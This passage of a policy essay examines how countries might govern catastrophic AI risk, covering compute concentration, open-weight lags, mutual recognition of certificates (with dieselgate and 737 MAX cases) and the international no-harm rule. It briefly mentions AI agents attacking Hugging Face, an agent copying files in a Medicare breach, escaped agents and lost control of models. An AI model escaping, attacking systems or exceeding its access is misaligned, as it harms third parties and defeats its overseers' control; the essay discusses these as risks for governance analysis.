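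A leader might supply much of this protection alone, as in a best-shot good. If the most capable model finds flaws in widely used software before a careless developer's model can exploit them, everyone who installs the fixes is safer. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach at the national level in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advising the United States to build resilience and ways of countering hostile AI without trying to win the race or slow it. This approach also discourages pausing, because a careful leader that stops work may lose its lead in defence as well.

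A software fix from the leader protects the people who install it even if the laxest developer doesn't cooperate. But a new method for keeping AI models under control protects the world only from the models of developers that use it, and the laxest developer is the most likely to skip a method that slows it down. Safety research can therefore start as a best-shot good, when someone makes the discovery, and become a weakest-link good once every developer has to apply it.

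Other defences depend on the people they are meant to protect. The main objection to relying on resilience is that it needs action and investment from far more people and organisations than nonproliferation does, as the researcher Stephen Downes notes in his summary of an essay by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. A leading laboratory can design a vaccine, but health services around the world have to deliver it, which brings back the weakest-link problem seen with smallpox.

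A leading developer may also hesitate to share its safety findings. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox," in which work that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too. Better tools for understanding what happens inside a model could improve oversight but also help a rival build a more dangerous system. The problem is smaller for emergency procedures, tests of safety properties and shutdown mechanisms, which reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

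A safety improvement can increase the overall risk of disaster even if it reaches everyone. Stafford and colleagues show that if deploying the most powerful available version of a technology becomes less dangerous, states may deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen a weaker version. In one of their examples with low enmity, both states rush whenever a single rushed deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Slightly above that level, the laggard can hold back, which lowers the overall risk. Reducing the chance from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, although large enough improvements lower it.

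### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a single developer holds this much power over the world. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful technology that will spread and change society much as earlier ones did. They recommend resilience as the main answer to catastrophic risk, and argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. In a presentation of the same name, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and describes preparations for catastrophic risk as unfinished but on track.

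A later essay in the series, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. On this view, the weakest-link argument counts against nonproliferation, the policy it is usually used to support. If one careless developer can undo everyone else's efforts, a plan that needs every developer to be careful is likely to fail, and the money might do more good in hospitals and network security. The example with twenty developers supports this, since better defences reduce the risk from all of them at once.

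The argument is weaker where defences have little time to work. Slow adoption would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test. Sceptics can fairly answer that the attack was far from a catastrophe and that ordinary security work can handle such intrusions. A new contagious pathogen would be a harder test of resilience because it could spread faster than many countries could respond. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. It still supports some of the same policy conclusions, on the grounds that falling behind in defence is especially dangerous if AI is not normal.

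Gomes makes a separate case against restricting open-weight models. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to unofficial tools and foreign providers, which regulators can monitor less closely. Countries that cannot train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies. As evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips past US export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools.

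This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the risk of catastrophe. An employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report is not much like someone seeking help with a pathogen. Gomes also accepts that the openness which helps poorer countries lets users remove safeguards, and proposes controls in the chips that run the models as a partial answer. The case against restriction is strongest for models no more dangerous than those already in circulation, since withholding one more would barely hinder an attacker. Restriction is easiest to justify for the first model that could give an attacker substantial new help, because even a delay would give defenders time to prepare.

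## How many countries could host a frontier developer with lax rules?

A careless developer adds little to catastrophic AI risk unless it can train a dangerous model or obtain someone else's. Very few countries have enough chips and power in one place to train a frontier model, so lax rules in most of the world have no effect on how companies build the most capable models. Many more countries could host a developer that starts from a published model or trains one as capable as last year's best.

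### What frontier training takes

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and their cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. A newcomer needs about two years to build a gigawatt-scale data centre, and by then, if the trend holds, a frontier run will cost about 12 times as much as it does today.

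Epoch AI projected that the largest single training runs, which already drew more than 100 megawatts at the time, would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts in 2030. It estimates that a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Amazon's computers, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost about $35 billion.

Cheap electricity saves a developer less than these figures suggest. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), which forecast training runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027, found that energy made up only 2–6% of development costs, far less than chips or staff. A country probably attracts developers more by connecting a large site to the grid quickly than by charging less for power. Skilled people are more widely spread than suitable sites. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred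 AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), but companies now produce over 90% of notable models.

### Where the chips are

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. The United States took 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

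The Chinese figures are uncertain, partly because of smuggled chips. In a note for the Federal Reserve (2026), staff using Epoch's separate data on large computing clusters treated the Chinese numbers as minimum estimates because so little information is public.

Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia illustrates the gap in computing power between China and the United States. It has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The largest training run in Epoch's published findings, for the American company xAI's Grok 4, used roughly $5\times10^{26}$ operations. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions, Horinger could repeat the Grok 4 run in about six months.

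But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, one at the end of 2026 needs about ten times as many operations as Grok 4 did. Colossus 2 could finish it in roughly three months, while Horinger would need almost five years. A country that could train last year's most advanced models can therefore still be far from able to train the current ones.

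How far China catches up depends partly on US policy on chip exports. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published an article defending export controls. The article estimated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

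Other countries are much further behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known site. Carnegie's researchers expect the gigawatt-scale projects in France and Australia to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) face the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a centre planned as one of the largest may be ordinary by the time it opens.

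Gulf states are the most obvious candidates to join the list, because they can offer developers energy and capital. They are also exposed to war. Epoch warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that adversaries may increasingly see such sites as a way to harm a rival.

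Many more countries could be hosts if the standard is only having some chips suited to training AI models. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute surveyed where cloud companies rent out AI chips. Their count, quoted by the consultancy Deloitte, found that 34 countries host public AI computing power and that 24 of them have chips suited to training. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, calls countries with training chips the Compute North, countries whose chips suit only running finished models the Compute South, and the rest Compute Deserts. But a country can qualify for the Compute North with a few suitable chips, and frontier training takes hundreds of thousands.

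Counting developers instead of chips gives a much shorter list. Schwab and colleagues checked whether each jurisdiction had a developer that had trained a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but estimates available in July 2026 put both companies below that threshold. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind notable models, according to a chart that the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch's data.

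### One model, three states

A country that hosts data centres may not control them. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates the location of data centres from the nationality of the companies that own them and the origin of the chips. The developer's home country is a separate matter, because developers rent much of the computing power they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

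Suppose a French company trains a model in the United Arab Emirates, in a data centre that belongs to an American cloud company. Each government then has a different way to intervene:

- The Emirates, as the host state, can inspect the site, attach conditions to its permits or cut off its power.
- The United States can order the cloud company to end the contract, and can restrict exports of further chips.
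- France can regulate the developer and the staff who work there.

If the Emirates had lax rules, either of the other two governments could still stop the run. Careless training can happen only if all three allow it, so this arrangement is safer than one in which the developer, the data centre and its owner are all based in one country with lax rules. However, each government may assume that another is doing the checking, and the American order would have little effect if the Emirates seized the building.

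### What could add more hosts

A developer that dislikes its home country's rules can threaten to leave. Moving a training run might only require a new rental contract, but moving the headquarters means persuading hundreds of specialists to emigrate. The Carnegie Endowment notes that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are making it harder to build in the United States, so companies have reasons to look abroad even if safety rules stay the same. Few foreign sites are large enough yet, and the United States attaches export conditions to American chips. These incentives don't show that companies have moved, but even an empty threat to leave could make a government reluctant to tighten its rules.

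The falling amount of computation needed to train a capable model is a stronger reason to expect more hosts. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, in January 2026, six months after Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the two models scored about the same on a combined index of AI capability. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations to train, about one eighty-sixth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch labels the Grok 4 estimate speculative, and xAI may have used its computers inefficiently, so the true rate of progress is probably lower than this comparison suggests. Even so, Kimi K2.5 falls below both the $10^{25}$ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk and California's threshold of $10^{26}$, so a threshold that covered the first model with a given ability can miss later models that match it.

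Using a model also gets cheaper. The price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year, according to Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* calculates that the total supply of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May. If supply kept growing at the same rate, a country with a constant 1% share would go from 200,000 to 660,000 in a year.

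Developers can also cut costs through *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than the original developer spent on them. But the copier needs access to the stronger model, so distillation works best on models already on sale and does little to spread the abilities of models that companies keep to themselves.

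### The open-weight lag

A country with no training capacity can still host a careless developer that adapts an open-weight model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average only four months behind the best closed ones, compared with an estimate of about three months in October 2025.

Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws is more relevant to catastrophic risk than average ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short cybersecurity tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months. In October, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months, using Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.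 The cyber gap is therefore about half a year, and it is not clear that it is still shrinking.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. However, it may resist some kinds of manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models.

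Such help is no longer expensive. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

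No single country controls these releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, Mistral Large 4 is French, and Amazon's Ergo is American. If one of these countries restricted publication, users could switch to a model from another, as long as it was capable enough.

### How fast does a fixed capability spread?

Suppose a dangerous capability costs $C_0$ to train today and the cost falls threefold a year. Better chips alone deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, so this assumes that better training methods contribute a further factor of two. After $t$ years the cost is

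$$C(t)=C_0\,3^{-t}$$

How many more actors can afford it depends on how budgets are distributed. Assume that the number of actors who can spend at least $c$ is proportional to $c^{-\alpha}$, and that budgets stay the same. The number who can afford the capability then grows by a factor of $3^{\alpha t}$, and it reaches ten times the original number after

$$t=\frac{\ln 10}{\alpha\ln 3}\approx\frac{2.1}{\alpha}\ \text{years}$$

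With $\alpha=1$, halving the price doubles the number of actors who can pay it. If five organisations can afford $1 billion today, 50 can afford the same capability in 2.1 years, when it costs $100 million, and 500 can in 4.2 years, when it costs $10 million. Each tenfold increase would instead take about one year if $\alpha=2$, 4.2 years if $\alpha=0.5$, and 5.8 years if $\alpha=1$ but only chips improve.

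The more organisations there are, the more likely it is that at least one is reckless. If each independently has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 23% among five organisations and 92% among 50. Counting the organisations that can pay probably overstates how quickly capable developers appear, since a newcomer also needs staff and chips. But the count also leaves out open-weight release, which can make a capability available to everyone within months, at no training cost to them.

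During the same 2.1 years, a frontier training run becomes about 14 times as expensive if costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year. Few developers can therefore afford to train at the frontier, even as any given capability becomes affordable to more of them. Which trend matters more depends on the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders with newer models may stay ahead of attackers with older ones, so the greatest danger may still come from frontier models. Human bodies do not improve from year to year, so a model that could help someone start a pandemic stays dangerous after it becomes cheap, unless vaccines and disease monitoring improve enough to compensate.

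### Bargaining among a few hosts

If only a few countries can host frontier training, an agreement among them could cover all of it without most of the world's governments taking part. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governance could concentrate on five to ten companies. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Stanford HAI finds that nearly all the computing power behind notable models depends on chips from a single Taiwanese manufacturer.

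Belfield also says the argument would fail if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if developers could not concentrate enough electricity, or if training methods became much more efficient or worked across many distant sites. Neither of the first two has stopped developers from building ever larger sites. Kimi K2.5 suggests that training is becoming more efficient, but so far this has spread older capabilities rather than brought new countries to the frontier. Epoch has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. If such distributed runs become practical, several moderately equipped countries could jointly host a run too large for any one of them.

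Small numbers help cooperation. In the laboratory game described earlier, pairs of players cooperated far better than large groups did. But those players all gained from one another's effort, whereas the United States and China each have reasons to want the other to fall behind, as in the race models. A careless rival with a chance of winning makes each of them reluctant to slow down.

Their unequal positions make a bargain even harder. The United States, with seven times China's share of computing power, may think it can win without an agreement, and China may suspect that a limit on training is a way to make its disadvantage permanent. Export controls keep down the number of countries that could host a frontier developer, but they also make this suspicion more reasonable. Each side would want to check that the other was complying, which could be hard without access to the sites, as the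 Federal Reserve's difficulty in counting Chinese clusters suggests.

The two governments would also have to agree on rules for publishing model weights. Moonshot and Z.ai are Chinese, so the United States cannot stop the spread of near-frontier weights by regulating only its own companies. According to The Next Web, the US voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models so far does not cover open ones. If the two governments agreed on how to train models but let developers publish the weights, then at the current lag a new cyber capability would reach developers in every other country about half a year later.

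## What goes wrong when equivalence is applied to a risk that reaches everyone?

The case against relying on equivalence for catastrophic AI risk has five steps:

1. A finding of equivalence means that products from country B give people in country A the level of protection A has chosen.
2. Some AI catastrophes could reach A from a model that nobody ever brought into A.
3. The size of that danger depends on developers everywhere, including those whose products A never examines.
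4. Once such a catastrophe has begun, A cannot end its people's exposure by closing its market.
5. A's finding about B can therefore be correct while A's people face any amount of catastrophic risk.

This argument does not make equivalence harmful or product rules useless. It also leaves parts of the product model standing.

An escaped agent or a stolen model can reach country A without an importer, so the assumption that danger arrives with imports is wrong in both cases. It is partly right for misuse, because A can require an AI company to block dangerous requests from users in A, which makes an attack harder for someone who lives there. But that requirement doesn't cover an attacker in another country, and a contagious disease released there would still spread to A.

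Each country can still decide for itself how much risk is worth taking, because no scientific test settles that question. But it can no longer keep its own risk down to the level it chooses. If country A would accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and country C tolerates 1 in 100, people in both countries live with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 100.

Comparing two regimes is still useful, because B's developers contribute to the danger and A has good reason to check their tests, but it is no longer enough. The comparison leaves out any country that exports nothing to A, and even in B it covers only what developers sell, not the models they keep for internal use.

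The power to withdraw a bad product survives only where a warning comes early and the importer controls whatever is causing the harm.

### Two careful countries and a third

Suppose A and B have strict, equivalent rules and accept each other's certificates. C has lax rules and hosts a developer that sells to neither. The harm that people in A can expect from AI has two parts:

$$R_A=L(s_A)+G(d_A,d_B,d_C)$$

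Here $L$ is local harm, which depends on A's import standard $s_A$, and $G$ is harm from a worldwide catastrophe, which depends on how careful developers in each country are ($d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$). A's standard may influence $d_B$, because B's developer wants to sell in A, but it does not affect $d_C$.

In the table, A imports all of its AI diagnostic tools from B. The developers in A and B each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer in C has a 2% chance. These chances are independent, and the numbers are invented for illustration.

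| What changes | AI misdiagnoses in A per 10,000 patients | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2.2% |
| A halves the error rate it accepts | 10 | 2.2% |
| A bans all foreign AI products | 0 | 2.2% |
| A's import rules also make B's developer perfectly safe | 10 | 2.1% |
| C's developer becomes as careful as the others | 20 | 0.3% |

Equivalence between A and B gives A's patients exactly the protection their government chose, and the government can increase that protection by tightening its rules. But the same government could not keep the chance of catastrophe below 0.5% with any import rule. C's developer might take more care in return for access to a large market, but only if it wanted to sell there.

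### Choosing the most lenient certifier

Recognition can also lower protection among the countries that take part. Suppose several countries agree that a certificate from any of them opens every market. If $s_j$ is the strictness of certifier $j$ and developers choose the easiest one, everyone's effective standard is

$$s=\min_j s_j$$

With certifiers at 9, 8 and 5, products enter all three countries at 5. A new member can lower that figure but cannot raise it. The treaty creates a weakest-link problem for local harms as well as global ones.

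Developers do not always choose the most lenient certifier, because some customers pay more for a product that has passed a demanding test. But customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe, so developers probably have a stronger incentive to choose a lenient certifier for catastrophic risks.

European car approval had this structure, since one national authority's approval is valid across the EU (European Court of Auditors, *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal*, 2019). According to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016), carmakers could choose among 28 authorities and often ran the tests in their own laboratories while paid testing firms watched. In September 2015 the US environmental regulator accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions standards. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide contained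 software that detected laboratory tests and turned on the full emissions controls during them.

The software might have fooled a strict authority too, so this case does not clearly show that carmakers sought out lenient ones. But the problem went well beyond one company's software. A European Parliament inquiry (2017) found large gaps between test results and real driving for most of the diesel cars measured. The European Commission's own research centre had reported such a gap in 2011, four years before an American regulator, outside the recognition system, exposed Volkswagen.

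The EU has since added several safeguards:

- The Commission can review the work of national authorities, test cars itself, and suspend or withdraw approvals. It can also fine companies up to €30,000 per car, according to EUbusiness.
- Member states must test cars already on the road. They can act against non-compliant ones on their own territory without waiting for the authority that approved them.
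- Independent third parties may run their own emissions tests, although the cost may deter them.

Regulators could adapt most of this to AI by retesting released models and letting any member suspend a certificate. That would help stop the common level from sinking to 5, but it would not affect C, whose developer never applies for a certificate. Correction after the fact was also slow for cars. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million of them, but the limited data available to the European Court of Auditors suggested only a small effect on nitrogen oxide emissions.

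### What importers could do about the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows how well importers can protect themselves after a trusted foreign regulator fails. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had an agreement with its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), on accepting each other's safety work. EASA's director told the European Parliament that under this agreement the agency became less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved, according to the aviation news service AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021).

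The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA accepted it the same month. EASA had concentrated on the new features brought to its attention, such as the engines and cockpit displays. The aircraft also had MCAS, software that could push its nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" as new or critical.

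On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 more. On 11 March China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. EASA suspended flights on 12 March, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Fortune (2019) reported that Britain and Australia broke with a long-standing convention of following the FAA.

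The importers' orders worked at once, because no airline could fly the aircraft into, within or out of the EU. EASA then reviewed the flight controls itself and found a wiring fault that could also have pushed the nose down. Its director announced closer independent reviews of American aircraft. Two members of the US Congress responded by asking their government to confirm that the new policy did not violate the agreement, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021).

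GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found American and European aircraft certification largely similar. Part of the problem was that a certificate shows only that a product complies with the rules. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety. A country that accepts another's certificate therefore also accepts any risks those rules fail to cover.

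Grounding protected the importers because the danger ended when the aircraft stopped flying, and each importer controlled its own airspace. Of the AI harms sorted earlier, only those from hiring and diagnostic tools fit this pattern well, provided that employers and hospitals have an alternative to the tools. Banning a model can't undo the effect of a deepfake on a vote that has already taken place, or stop a cyberattack launched from abroad. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, there is no product whose grounding would stop it. If control of a model were lost, A could shut down only the copies in its own data centres.

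Importers of the 737 MAX also had a warning they could act on. The two crashes killed 346 people, and grounding the plane could still protect almost everyone who might have flown on it afterward. A first AI catastrophe could be far larger. Smaller incidents may well come before it, but a warning helps an importer only if it has something to suspend, and Australia had nothing to suspend after the Medicare breach.

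### The case for equivalence

Competent evaluators are scarce, and recognizing another country's review saves their time. EASA put about 20 experts on the 737 MAX for about 20 months, or about 33 years of expert work on one aircraft. If 24 countries each repeated a review of that size, they would need about 800 years of expert work. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model before any of the reviews was finished.

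The shortage is likely to last. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, Hart (2019) said that aviation regulators worldwide were finding it increasingly difficult to hire and keep leading technologists. For AI, Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

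Recognition also lets countries divide the work. If A tests whether models can help with biological weapons and B tests their hacking ability, both learn more than if they ran the same tests. Smaller countries could use results they can't produce themselves. Qiao and colleagues want shared evaluations whose results other countries can compare and review, which would also make lenient certifiers easier to spot. For biased hiring tools and faulty medical devices, these benefits have no downside.

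A minimum standard would remove much of the worry about leniency. If A and B accept no certificate below 7, the certifier at 5 must improve or stay out, and each member can still demand more of its own firms. EASA's discovery of the wiring fault suggests that some duplicate checking remains worthwhile.

The best reply to the three-country example is that C may barely matter. So few countries can host frontier training that A and B might contain nearly every dangerous developer. A floor that covered those developers from the start of training, including models they never sell, would then remove much of the risk. This reply is good as long as dangerous capabilities stay expensive. But the protection would come from the controls A and B impose on their own territory. They could impose those controls without accepting each other's certificates, and accepting certificates would not be a substitute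 for them.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a form of recognition based on private regulators instead of national ones. Governments would set the outcomes that regulation must achieve and license private organisations to find ways to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while governments would audit their results and could revoke their licences. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.

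A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. In Hadfield and Clark's main example, seven private regulators check facial recognition for bias. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects one that uses human juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects three that examine only training data. A company that hires a regulator licensed by all three countries can sell in all of them, although each country may set its own fairness targets. Companies face fewer duplicate checks, and no government has to accept a method it distrusts.

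This is a good answer to the problem of lenient certifiers, at least for bias, because Canada's decision to trust the juries does not open Japan's market. Standards still face some downward pressure, since a company that prefers the juries may lobby Japan to accept them. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that a poorer country could free-ride on richer countries' oversight. That works only while some government keeps auditing. They cite the 737 MAX as a warning against underfunding government oversight.

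The scheme is harder to run for catastrophic risk. A government can count road accidents and revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many, but it cannot wait for pandemics to happen before it judges a regulator. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest that an expert group judge whether a licensed testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that attackers could not get substantial help from the model. This is a sensible substitute, but it relies on an opinion about tests instead of a measured outcome. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three AI developers are too few to support a healthy market of regulators, so competition may be weak.

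A licence requirement in A and B also does not reach the developer in C. Hadfield and Clark count it as an advantage that the United States and China need not agree on technical standards, because each can license the regulators that achieve what it wants for "their own citizens". This is an advantage for facial recognition, but when the risk is a pandemic, the safety of each country's citizens also depends on what the other country's regulators allow. Hadfield and Clark concede that as powerful models spread through open weights and uncontrolled online access, governments will struggle to regulate bad actors at home and abroad, and will need additional tools.

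C could adopt the scheme itself and require every developer on its territory to hire a licensed tester, including developers that export nothing. A and B would then be safer, but only C can make this change to its law.

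## Must a state prevent AI harm to other countries?

Product rules leave each country to protect its own people at its own border. An older rule of international law, the *no-harm rule*, requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. If the rule covers AI, a state that hosts a frontier developer owes this duty even to countries that never imported the developer's models.

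### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a private smelter at Trail, in Canada, sent fumes across the border onto farms and forests in the American state of Washington. The two governments agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded compensation, told the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington, and held that Canada had a duty to make sure the smelter complied.

The *Corfu Channel* case began in 1946, when two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, never established who had laid the mines. It held Albania responsible in 1949 because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

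The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, turned these principles into 19 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover harm to people, property or the environment in any other state, even one that doesn't share a border with the state where the activity takes place. They cover both a small chance of disaster and a high chance of lesser but still significant harm. The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them, as the Commission's former rapporteur explains in a United Nations introduction. They bind states only where they reflect *customary international law*, the rules that states consistently follow and accept as law.

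In its July 2025 opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers climate change, a worldwide danger. Some governments had argued that it did not, because the damage is global and builds up from many sources. The court held that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, and that they must also regulate private companies, according to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*.

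The opinion makes it harder to argue that a state owes nothing to distant countries. But it is about the environment, and an AI-aided epidemic could kill millions of people without damaging it. *Climate justice* (2025) notes that the opinion was unanimous but is not legally binding.

### What due diligence requires

The standard of care is *due diligence*, which the International Law Commission describes as the care "expected of a good Government". The standard applies to a state's conduct, so a careful state does not break the rule just because an accident happens. More dangerous activities require more care, richer states must do more than poorer ones, and every state must keep up with new technology.

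Weak domestic law is a poor excuse for failing to prevent harm to other countries. During the American Civil War, Britain failed to stop a shipyard from supplying the warship *Alabama* to the Confederacy. Britain later argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, the United States could not defend itself by saying that no federal law allows it to stop a dangerous AI training run.

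The table applies the main duties in the 2001 articles to a host state.

| Duty | What the articles require | What it would mean for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Examine possible harm abroad before authorizing the activity | Have someone assess what the model may be able to do, and how it could escape or leak |
| Authorization | Require permission in advance, including for major changes and existing activities | License large training runs, and review the licence if agents gain internet access |
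| Notification | Send the assessment to states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for replies | Inform almost every government |
| Consultation | Seek agreement on precautions, without giving others a veto | Negotiate over testing, security and emergency plans |
| Emergency warning | Alert affected states without delay | Report an escaped agent or stolen weights at once |

The disclosure laws in California and New York fall well short of these duties, since neither requires a licence to train.

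Notification would be the hardest duty to carry out. The International Law Commission wrote its articles on transboundary harm with a few affected states in mind, although it suggests using international organisations when information concerns many. The articles also require a government to wait up to six months for replies before it authorises a risky activity. Open-weight models have recently taken about that long to match the cyber abilities of the best closed ones, and a government that believes it is in a race is unlikely to wait six months.

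A state that receives no notification can request one if it documents its reasons, but a foreign government would struggle to document the danger of a model that only its developer has seen. During the consultations that follow a request, the state can ask the host state to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The host state may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to national security, though it must share as much as it can. If the talks fail, the host state can let the training go ahead as long as it takes the other states' interests into account.

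### Harm that travels through networks

The 2001 articles cover only harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude the effects of economic and social policy, so it required the harm to follow from the activity's physical nature, with no policy decision in between. In its example, the articles cover the danger that a weapons stockpile explodes by accident, but not the danger that a government uses the weapons in a war.

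An AI agent that escapes and disables a foreign hospital's equipment resembles the accidental explosion, because nobody decided to cause the harm. A lawyer could still object that software instructions are not a physical process like fumes or fire. Misuse fits less well, because if a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, the harm depends on the terrorist's choice, much as the harm from stockpiled weapons depends on a decision to fire them. An agent that only copies files, as in the Medicare breach, probably causes no physical harm.

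*Corfu Channel* may cover some of these gaps, since Albania was responsible regardless of who had laid the mines. A state that knows attackers are using computers on its territory and does nothing is in a similar position. But governments have not settled whether this duty to act binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed it only as a voluntary norm. A group that includes the American lawyer Harold Koh has published statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each signed by more than 100 leaders in the field. The group also plans to address AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

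### Foreseeability when experts disagree

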